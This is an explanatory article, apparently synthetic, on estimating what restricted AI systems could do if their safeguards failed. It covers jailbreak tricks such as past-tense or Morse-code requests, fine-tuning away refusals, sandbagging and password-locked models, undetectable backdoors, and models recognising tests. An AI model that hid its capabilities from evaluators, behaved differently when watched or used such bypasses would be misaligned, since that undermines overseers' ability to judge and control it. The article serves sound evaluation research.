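# Estimating what a deliberately restricted AI system could do if its restriction failed

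## What a restriction on an AI system is, and what it may leave intact

Developers often place restrictions on the AI systems they release, meaning they add or leave out something so that the system does less than it otherwise would. A chatbot asked how to break into a computer network may refuse to explain, hand the question to a weaker chatbot, spend very little computing on it, or lack the relevant knowledge because its developer kept that material out of the training data. Restrictions sometimes fail because users find wordings that get past them or someone steals the model. Estimating what the system could do if that happened is a branch of AI evaluation, the testing of AI systems for what they can do and how they behave.

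Developers' safety commitments can depend on this estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks typically rely on if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological or chemical weapon, the developer will tighten security, limit access and monitor use. The frameworks commonly call for developers to test a model's capabilities before adding safeguards and to assess the remaining risk afterwards. A developer that tested only the restricted product could miss that the condition for acting had been met.

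### How a language model is made and run

Nearly all the systems at issue are built around a large language model. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to score every possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights. During pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and its mistakes lead to small corrections to the weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant.

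Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use both techniques to make the model useful and to make it refuse some requests. Anyone else who has the model's weights can use the same techniques to remove a restriction.

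Inference is the use of a model after training, and inference compute is the computing used while it works on a task. Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they have room for more of it. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or helpers. A model that could otherwise only describe a task may be able to carry it out if it has a web browser, a command line and a place to keep notes. A system, such as ChatGPT, is a model, such as GPT-5, together with its scaffolding, filters and interface.

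### Why "could do" needs a condition

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. In a dim room or when distracted, Kevin gets vases wrong, but he still has the skill. He could also score perfectly without the skill if he had seen the same vases before and memorised the labels. Cognitive scientists call the skill competence, and its expression on a particular occasion performance. The distinction also applies to language models. A base model may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format and still, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

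Harding and Sharadin define ability roughly as follows: a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method of picking words from the model's scores, and any filters around the model. On this definition, a refusal counts neither for nor against the ability, because it is not an attempt. The evaluator has to set it aside and find conditions under which the model does attempt the task. But the more outputs the evaluator sets aside, the weaker the evidence from the rest.

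"Some set of background conditions" is too broad for practical purposes, and Harding and Sharadin accept that an evaluator must say which conditions are fixed and which may vary. Someone using a commercial chatbot through a web page can usually change only the prompt. A thief with a copy of the weights can change everything, including the weights. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture, so a fine-tuned copy would be a different model and its abilities would not belong to the original. That convention is reasonable for comparing models, but an evaluator worried about theft must also consider what a fine-tuned copy could do.

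What an AI system could do depends on the type of access, the tools, the budget and the user's skill, so any answer must specify them. The same system may be harmless when used by a student with a free account and an afternoon, but dangerous when used by a state agency with stolen weights and a team of engineers. Latent capability is what a system could do under some stated change (a better prompt, more computing, tools, further training) but does not do as deployed. Measured performance is its score under one particular test set-up. Elicitation is the work of getting a system to perform as well as it can on a task.

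Published scores often leave out the test set-up. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of papers that test language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. In their view, a capability claim without its set-up is a claim about a testing configuration. They also show how modest handicaps compound. If nine aspects of a set-up each preserve 90% of what the model could do, and act independently, 39% remains. They acknowledge that real handicaps are not independent, so the figure only illustrates the danger.

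### Where restrictions sit

Some restrictions sit outside the model. A safeguard classifier is a separate program that watches requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those in a restricted area. It leaves the weights alone, so when it fails the user gets the full model. It may fail to recognise a disguised request, or a harmful job that the user has split into harmless-looking parts. Anyone who copies the weights can run them elsewhere without the classifier. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore treats classifiers as an extra option for developers who keep their models behind an interface. Classifiers vary in how often they fail, but testers at the British AI Security Institute had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system they tried, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

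When a restricted system reroutes requests to a weaker model, its test score on those requests largely reflects the weaker model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, share one underlying model, but Fable 5's classifiers pass hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

Other restrictions lie in how the developer runs the model. The developer may place instructions ahead of the user's first message, withhold tools, cap the length of the work or set a low level of effort. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists five effort levels for the Fable and Mythos models, from "low" to "max". Such settings usually exist to save money and time, and "failure" may only mean that a customer chose a higher one. Instructions are a little different, since a user may be able to override them with a prompt. Once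 the restriction is gone, the model can do whatever more computing and better tools allow. This has no obvious upper limit, because someone can always pay for another attempt or build another tool.

Refusal is a trained behaviour. Developers reward a model for declining harmful requests, then train it further against known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round refusals. This training changes the weights, but it mostly affects what the model is disposed to do with its knowledge. Bengio and colleagues describe jailbreaks that put the request in Morse code or in a language rare in the training data, and a public contest that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks. Many current models resist most of the older tricks, though people keep finding new ones. Someone who can fine-tune the model may not need a trick. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024), an organisation that tests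 AI models, classes ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, meaning that they are weak evidence of underlying ability and that a small amount of training would probably remove them. It contrasts them with "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, which have no obvious fix. METR offered this classification as an informed guess and had not tested it by experiment.

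Developers often test a helpful-only model, a variant that was never trained to refuse harmful requests or has had that training removed. This comes closest to directly observing what a refusing model would do if it complied.

The remaining restrictions concern what the model knows. Unlearning is training meant to remove a particular skill or body of knowledge. Data filtering leaves certain material out of the training data, and a developer may also choose not to train a model on, say, hacking exercises. The difference matters when the restriction fails, because unlearning may only suppress the knowledge, in which case a little further training can bring much of it back. Bengio and colleagues call current unlearning methods non-robust. If filtering succeeds, the model never learns the material, so an attacker has to supply it, either by further training or perhaps in the prompt.

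Filtering has its own weaknesses. Filters make mistakes, and unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Some early language models also acquired knowledge that their training data did not seem to contain. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering is a durable safeguard against knowledge related to biological threats, but found signs that it is less effective against harmful behaviours that require no precise information. A model can piece together abusive text from ordinary language, for example, but it needs specific details to produce a laboratory protocol.

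One product can have several restrictions at once. Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's hacking abilities during training, then released it in the spring of 2026 with classifiers to block high-risk requests and a choice of effort levels. Security professionals could apply to a verification programme for legitimate work. An outsider who saw such a system score zero on a hacking test could not tell from the score alone whether the skill was missing, blocked or short of computing time.

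### Restriction by design and sandbagging

Sandbagging is underperformance on a test that hides what a model can do. The worrying kind is strategic, where a model does badly on purpose, for instance because a good score would lead to restrictions on its release. A designed restriction differs in that the developer knows about it, can usually compare the model with and without it, and has no need to disguise it, so refusals are recognizable as refusals. With strategic sandbagging, nobody has the unrestricted version, and the wrong answers look like honest mistakes.

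This difference is a problem for the definition of ability given above. Harding and Sharadin suggest checking whether a model is attempting a task by changing relevant and irrelevant details of the question. If the model is attempting the task, its answer should change only when the relevant details do. A model that imitates a weaker one would probably pass this check and still fail the test, and an evaluator would attribute the failure to lack of skill.

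Underperformance that people cause can look the same to an evaluator as underperformance the model chooses. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that developers could instil sandbagging by accident, through shallow unlearning or through training that punishes open refusals and leaves quiet underperformance in their place. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail the specific tasks in an evaluation while keeping the skills those tasks are meant to test. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates two kinds of underperformance that a model chooses: hiding a dangerous capability, and holding back effort on safety work, such as reviewing code for security flaws, where the overseer often has no answer key to check against.

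The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that some models could sandbag when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. Researchers therefore study sandbagging in model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw to test methods for finding or removing it. The usual one is the password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a certain string.

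Several test methods work for both designed restriction and sandbagging, so experiments on one bear on the other. The main example is training the model on correct answers to the task, which acts on performance directly, so the evaluator does not need to know why performance was low. Taylor and colleagues found that a single correct demonstration restored full performance in their sandbagging models, while training against refusals did not work. A helpful-only model therefore deals with refusal but gives no assurance about sandbagging. Results from the shared methods may still depend on what caused the underperformance. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, traced the sandbagging in their models to a direction in the internal activity, which differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning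 had produced the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

### One system, four scores

Suppose a system takes a test made up of hacking exercises. As deployed, it scores only 10%, mostly because of refusals. Without the refusals, it scores 35%. The evaluators then add tools, which raises the score to 50%, and finally fine-tune the system, which raises the score to 60%. Each of these invented scores measures something different.

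| Set-up | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 10% | What does an ordinary user get by asking plainly? |
| Refusals removed | 35% | What does a user get who has beaten the refusals but has only a chat window? |
| Tools added | 50% | What does a user get who has beaten the refusals and can build software around the model? |
| Fine-tuned as well | 60% | What does someone get who can also train the model, such as a thief with the weights? |

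Each score is a lower bound on what the system can do, provided that the model had not memorised the answers. The bound also holds for anyone with more access, since they can ignore what they do not need, but it does not hold for anyone with less, so the 60% is no guide to what a user with only a chat window will achieve.

An upper bound is a level that the system will not exceed under the stated condition, and none of the four scores is an upper bound by itself. To turn the 60% into one, the evaluators need an argument that they tried at least as hard and as skilfully as any real attacker would. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this testing with "bounding adversaries", stand-ins at least as dangerous as the people the developer is worried about. This may be feasible for a model sold through an interface, but it is much harder for one whose weights anybody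 can download, because the stand-in would have to match the whole machine learning research community, including whatever methods it invents later.

The elicitation gap is the difference between measured performance and the best performance that better elicitation would have reached. If the evaluators want to know what a thief could do and stop at 35%, their gap is at least 25 points, and possibly more, because nobody knows whether 60% was the best available. If they want to know what a user with only a chat window could do, the same 35% might leave hardly any gap. The steps also don't measure the strength of each restriction separately. The tools added 15 points to a model that had already stopped refusing, but they might have added almost nothing to the system as deployed. Some of the last 10 points may be skill that the fine-tuning taught rather than skill the model already had.

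Evaluators can add a safety margin to the measured score to account for elicitation methods that they overlooked or that someone will invent later. In a companion report to its guidelines, METR (2024) gives two reasons for a margin: the developer may keep improving the system before the next round of tests, and outsiders may improve it themselves, particularly if they have stolen the weights. A margin of 10 points would raise the 60% to a working estimate of 70%. Whether 10 points is enough depends on how fast elicitation methods improve and how good the evaluators' own attempt was.

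## What testing from the outside can rule out

Outside testing, also called behavioural or black-box testing, means sending inputs to a system and judging its outputs without examining its weights. If a system breaks into a practice network, that success sets a lower bound on what it can do. If it fails, the evaluator learns only that it did not succeed with that prompt, those tools and that budget. The evaluator has to add an assumption to turn failures into an upper bound.

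Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that a model's test failures show inability only if we assume the model is cooperative, meaning that it passes every test it can. Without that assumption, a capable model can in principle give exactly the answers a weaker model would give, and no question, however hard, would distinguish them. A weaker model cannot pretend to be more capable in the same way, because if it cannot tell two inputs apart, it has to treat them alike and will get at least one wrong when they need different answers.

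This theorem shows that a perfect imitation exists, but a real model might not be able to produce it. The model would have to predict which questions the weaker model gets wrong, and what wrong answers it gives. A tester can catch an imperfect imitation, but as Mahran points out, the mismatch only shows that the tested model differs from that particular weaker model. The tested model could still be an honest model with unusual weaknesses.

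When the developer chose the restriction, the evaluator can usually see that the system isn't cooperating, and can often restore cooperation by removing the restriction. Even with cooperation, in practice the test results give an upper bound on what the system could do only if the evaluator tried at least as hard as a real attacker would.

### Counting failures

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and any higher p would make it smaller still. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failures and no successes, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

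The true success rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean about 10,000 successes over a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million failures in a row.

The same arithmetic gives the number of tests needed to find something rare. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that an evaluator needs 2,996 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs on one input in 1,000, and 4,606 tests for a 99% chance. These figures also assume that the tests are independent. If the evaluator writes 300 exercises from one template, a single gap in the model's knowledge could make it fail all of them, so the results are much weaker evidence than those of 300 independent tests.

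Safety tests often take only one or a few answers to each question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. They first generated one answer per request by always taking the model's highest-scoring next fragment of text. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers at random for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

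An automated judge classified answers as harmful or harmless, and its mistakes add up over so many answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests by mistake. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made such mistakes less often, at least on that model's answers.

### When use differs from testing

The rule of three applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings, not meant to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that putting a harmful request in the past tense can get round a model's refusal training. An evaluator who saw 300 refusals of requests in the present tense would have no bound on how often the model answers requests in the past tense.

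Srivastava considers a model that behaves safely unless the input contains some trigger, which appears in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of real ones. For example, a self-driving car might be tested mostly on dry roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region. If the trigger always causes unsafe behaviour, any method of estimating the rate of unsafe behaviour in real use from m random tests will have an average error of at least (δ/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ for at least one of two models, this one or one that is always safe. If the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in half of real inputs, an evaluator who runs 3,000 tests will most likely see nothing wrong, and the bound on the average error will still be about 12 percentage points.

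Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not always help. Srivastava describes a trigger scattered so evenly among the possible inputs that every question has the same small chance of hitting it. Refusals are probably easier to probe, since a partly successful jailbreak gives the attacker an idea of what to try next. A password is closer to Srivastava's trigger, because a nearly correct password usually gets the same response as a completely wrong one.

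### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers can rarely test a model as many times as people will use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a small sample of queries by estimating each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the behaviour when someone sends that query once. If the model refuses a query 99.9% of the time, an ordinary test will probably record that the query failed to produce the behaviour, but its elicitation probability may be as high as 0.1%.

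They then use the ten queries with the highest probabilities to estimate how fast the maximum rises as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the highest scores should lie roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, under fairly general conditions. They extend this line to forecast the maximum for a larger number of queries.

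The rise can be steep, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in nine million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 3,000. If the line continued, the worst query in 10,000 would produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 14% of the time. A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no failures.

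Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low, and so falsely reassuring, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

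Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt to what they see. Jones and colleagues checked it on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, and a product that handles billions of queries would need a longer extrapolation. The method also assumes that elicitation probabilities rise smoothly. This is plausible for refusals, where some wordings come closer to working than others, but much less so for a password-locked model, because queries without the password may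 give no hint of how the model behaves with it.

Angell and colleagues later found a way to estimate the probabilities with much less computing, though it requires access to the model's internals. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, collect answers from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful answer with 10% probability and the original with 0.01% probability, that answer counts as one thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

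### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes what a model does when the input has a secret feature. Cryptographers have proved that a malicious trainer can hide some backdoors from any practical test.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Its example is a bank that buys a model for approving loans. A dishonest supplier keeps a secret key and can use it to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. Without the key, a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the supplier's model and an untampered version differ. The proof works for any classifier. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does, and that the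 tester has realistic computing power.

For two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, the backdoor provably stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. This stronger result assumes that different mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it does not cover the deep networks behind language models.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend the stronger result to deep networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, but need stronger assumptions. They assume that all developers, honest or dishonest, scramble their finished models with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works without changing what it does. For language models, they also assume a method of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

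*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that doesn't rely on obfuscation. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell the altered network from one without the backdoor. But the network's first layer must be random and frozen, and its later layers must roughly preserve distances between inputs. The backdoor is also rather narrow. It lets its owner find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, but it doesn't hide a skill in the network.

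These assumptions mostly fail for an ordinary developer's restriction. The theorems all assume a trainer who sets out to hide something and keeps the means of using it. A developer who trains a model to refuse has no such plan, and evaluators already know that the restriction exists and want to know how much capability it holds back. Refusal training also doesn't create a cryptographic lock, which is why people without a key keep finding ways past it. Even a deliberate password may not be well hidden. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that anyone who reads the model's code can find the password in the simplest kind of backdoor. A password learned through fine-tuning is harder to read off, but fine-tuning gives it no cryptographic protection.

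The theorems matter more to someone who has reason to distrust the developer, such as a regulator testing a foreign company's model through an interface. If that company is skilled and dishonest enough, outside testing alone cannot rule out a hidden trigger.

### Access to weights and training records

Evaluators who work with the developer can go beyond outside testing by testing the model without its restriction and reading the training record. If the record shows that the developer filtered out a subject, evaluators have a reason to expect the model not to know it. This reason depends on the filter having worked and the record being accurate, but not on the model's cooperation.

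Le and colleagues say that tests that only vary the input give a lower bound, and they cite an argument that tampering with the weights or internal activity gives a more conservative, upper-bound estimate. That is reasonable if the people we are worried about can only write prompts, since a strong tampering attack probably gets more out of the model than they could. If someone might steal the weights, a failed tampering attack doesn't set an upper bound, because it only shows that one attack failed under one set-up.

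Evaluators can also overcome the problem of rare triggers by reading the model's internal activity with a probe, a small program that uses this activity to predict whether some feature is present. Srivastava shows that with a probe for the trigger, the number of samples needed depends on the probe's accuracy rather than on how rare the trigger is in tests. But the evaluator has to know how accurate the probe is and needs samples of real use, which may not exist before release. A probe's failure to find a feature is also weak evidence that the feature is absent, because, as Mahran notes, the model may treat two internal states differently even if the probe gives the same reading for both.

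Another option is to check how the model was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove mathematically that it followed an agreed procedure, including its choice of random numbers. The proof would take considerably more work than the training, and would be much harder to arrange if the trainer also designed the procedure, as AI companies do. Goldwasser and colleagues also found that a backdoor may still work after further training. Adding random noise to inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the secret alterations that trigger it are.

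### Reporting an inner and an outer estimate

Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proposes reporting capability as the gap between an inner and an outer estimate. The inner estimate contains the strategies that evaluators have got the system to carry out, and random mixtures of them. The outer estimate contains every strategy that the tests have not ruled out. What the system can do within a given budget lies between the two. Evaluators can stop testing when the gap is small enough. The size of the gap also limits how wrong they can be about new tasks that involve the same situations and actions.

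To shrink the outer estimate, evaluators choose a scoring rule, work out the best score the system could get under it, and rule out any strategy that would score better. Liu gets this best score by assuming that evaluators have found a strategy known to be close to the system's best, but that is what evaluators of a restricted system are trying to establish. If the system was refusing or holding back, the best score they saw is too low, and they will rule out things it can do. The method therefore still requires evaluators to assume cooperation and good elicitation.

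The number of tests needed is also a serious obstacle. For just ten questions with four possible answers each, and a fairly loose tolerance, Liu's formula guarantees success only with more than 10⁴⁹ tests. Fewer might be enough, but Liu also proves that when high accuracy is required, the number needed grows exponentially with the size of the task set. For open-ended use, where the exact same situation is very unlikely to occur twice, no finite number of tests reduces the worst-case error.

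The proposal is still useful for reporting results. For the system described earlier, which scored 60% on hacking exercises after fine-tuning, an evaluator with no argument for a ceiling would report a range from 60% to 100%, which shows the reader how much remains unknown. An argument for a ceiling can come from what the system lacks. Liu proves that if two equally likely situations look identical to a system but need opposite answers, reasoning cannot raise its accuracy above 50%. An exercise that requires a secret code the system has never seen has this kind of ceiling until someone gives the system a tool that can fetch the code.

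### When a model can recognise a test

A test input can also differ from real use because it looks like a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) define evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish tests from real use. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored higher than its predecessors.

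A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and even if it does, its behaviour may not change. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes found an internal distinction between test and real prompts in all six models studied, but this does not show that the distinction affects the models' answers.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%, meaning that most complied about equally often whether or not they thought they were being observed. It also cites work in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes tests for covert misbehaviour in which reasoning about being tested made models behave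 better, and removing that reasoning could make them behave worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

Most of this evidence concerns how models choose to behave rather than what they can do. Li and colleagues name two ways evaluation awareness could distort a capability test. A model might sandbag, which would make its score too low. It might also exploit the fact that the task is a test, for example by finding a shortcut to the expected answer. Its score would then be too high, so it would not even be a lower bound on the skill.

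A classifier or a cap on computing works the same way whether or not the model recognises a test. Evaluation awareness therefore matters mainly for refusals, and for what the model does once the evaluator has removed the other restrictions. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, because going from 300 failures to 3,000 lowers the upper bound on the model's success rate from 1% to 0.1% only for inputs that look like tests.

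Test inputs taken from real use would be harder to recognise as tests. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past queries or from a small trial release, mainly so that the tests match later use. This approach is practical for common requests, but few ordinary users ask for help with a biological weapon, so evaluators have to write most of those tests themselves.

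## When further training reveals a capability and when it teaches one

In the invented hacking test described earlier, fine-tuning raised the system's score from 50% to 60%, either by revealing skill the model already had or by teaching it more. The evaluators record 60% in both cases, but the source of the skill affects what they can conclude about how well anyone else could get the model to perform.

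If the fine-tuning revealed the skill, a user who can't change the weights might bring it out with a good enough prompt, so 50% is probably too low an estimate for a determined user with tools. If the fine-tuning taught the skill, that user will probably stay near 50%, but a thief with better training examples than the evaluators had could pass 60%, because a taught skill is more likely to keep improving with better examples. Once training has revealed a skill, more examples of the same kind should add little.

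The difference between revealing a capability and teaching one matters for misuse because teaching usually takes more resources, which limits who can do it. If teaching a model to hack took only an afternoon, it would be as dangerous as revealing the skill in an afternoon. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, while a capability that the model lacks presents a higher and more predictable barrier. Much of that barrier is the difficulty of getting training examples. A beginner might find 20 solved exercises on the internet, but someone who can write 800 correct solutions to advanced exercises is already a skilled hacker.

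Redwood Research describes two common elicitation methods. Developers can prompt a helpful-only model, which they can reuse to test many capabilities, or fine-tune a model for one particular dangerous task. Only fine-tuning can teach the model the capability that developers are trying to measure.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. Each example has a question and a correct answer, called a label. If the model assigns probability p to the label, encoding the label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when the probability is 50%, about 0.1 bits when it is 93%, and about 10 bits when it is 0.1%.

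Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the first label in a code based on the model's predictions, so a label to which the model gives a high probability takes few bits. Both then train their copies on that label, which keeps the copies identical, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the second label. They repeat this for each remaining label, and once Bob has the last one, he can build the same finished model as Alice.

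Some of the bits that Alice sent never became part of the model. The finished model still makes errors on new questions of the same kind, and those errors show how many bits per label it would still need. Subtracting this remainder gives the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here n is the number of examples, and ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's loss on label yᵢ for question xᵢ before it trained on that example. L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss per label on new questions. Developers can calculate both terms from ordinary training records and a separate test set.

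Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and both finish at 0.1 bits per label. Model A's loss drops after 20 examples and model B's after 800.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of labels during training | 20 × 1 + 980 × 0.1 = 118 bits | 800 × 1 + 200 × 0.1 = 820 bits |
| Cost with the finished model | 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits | 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits |
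| Excess description length | 18 bits | 720 bits |

Tests before and after training would give the same results for both models. But model A needed only 18 bits of information, enough to pick one of about 260,000 options. That could select among the model's existing skills, but it leaves little room for the content of a new one. Model B took in 40 times as much, which looks more like teaching a new skill.

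Repeating the training with fewer examples gives a second clue. With 100 labels, model A's excess is still 18 bits, or 0.18 bits per label, compared with 0.018 for 1,000 labels. Model B learns nothing from 100 labels, so its excess is zero, but with 1,000 it is 0.72 bits per label. Donoway and colleagues use these trends to distinguish the two processes. The excess per example falls steadily as the dataset grows if training is revealing a capability, but it may rise first if training is teaching one.

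### Proven properties and toy models

Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess is never negative on average if no training step is expected to make the model worse at new questions. Training for too long on too few examples can violate this condition. They also show that the average excess per example equals the model's average loss during training minus its loss after training, so it can't exceed the total improvement, which was 0.9 bits per label for both models above.

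An older measure, surplus description length, compares the learner with the best possible model, which is usually unknown. If training approaches that model, the per-example difference between the two measures shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

The excess also depends on how the evaluators train the model. If they had trained model A with much smaller adjustments at each step, its loss might have dropped only after 200 examples. Its excess would then have been 180 bits, even though it had the same capability before training. A small excess is therefore better evidence that a capability was present than a large excess is that it was absent. An excess of 720 bits could mean that the restricted model lacked the skill, or only that the evaluators trained it badly.

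Five toy models illustrate what else can move the number:

- When the labels are random, the model may memorise them, but this doesn't help with new questions, so the expected excess is zero.
- When the model already has a few candidate rules, one example can settle which applies. If eight rules each predict a different answer, the correct answer costs 3 bits and leaves one rule.
- When a rule applies only to rare questions, it adds little to the average. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of questions improves the average by 0.01 bits.
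- When a task requires K separate concepts and the model has to see each one, the excess per example rises, peaks at about 1.79K examples and then falls. For 100 concepts, the peak comes at about 179 examples.
- When the model must also learn an answer format, it usually learns the format first, which distorts the early part of the curve. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

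The problem in the rare-rule case could also affect safety tests. If only a small share of the test questions involve the dangerous step, a model could learn that step from scratch and still show a small excess.

Donoway and colleagues also claim that a label with little uncertainty can, in terms of mutual information, reveal a great deal about which rule is correct. This is wrong on average, because mutual information can't exceed the label's own uncertainty. A surprising yes-or-no answer can give more than 1 bit, but yes-or-no answers give at most 1 bit on average. One example can still improve a model a great deal, because the model can apply the rule that the example identifies to every later question.

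*Bits That Count* (2026) reports companion experiments on several model families and on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When a model already had the capability, a few bits from a single example could often unlock a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching a new capability took orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance. In the most convincing test, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a skill such as multiplication. They report that training on a later, related task then looked like revealing a capability, and needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, on models of up to 14 billion parameters (weights), far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

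### Where the line blurs

A model whose loss dropped after 150 examples would have an excess of 135 bits, which could mean that training revealed a deeply buried skill or taught a simple new one. Donoway and colleagues set no threshold for telling these apart. Many real tasks also involve both, since a model may already know how to program and need to learn only an unfamiliar hacking tool.

Training can also partly reveal and partly teach a fact that a model has already half learned. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model fine-tuned on medical terms and their code numbers learned a pair faster when it already had a weak association between the two. One explanation, which the paper calls somewhat speculative, is that training shifted probability towards answers that the model already treated as plausible.

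Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call training elicitation if it increases the likelihood of behaviours the model could already practically produce within a limited budget, and creation if it makes new behaviours practical within that budget. The training method alone doesn't show which has happened. Supervised fine-tuning can pass on solutions from a stronger model, while reinforcement learning may only make the model's own rare successes more common.

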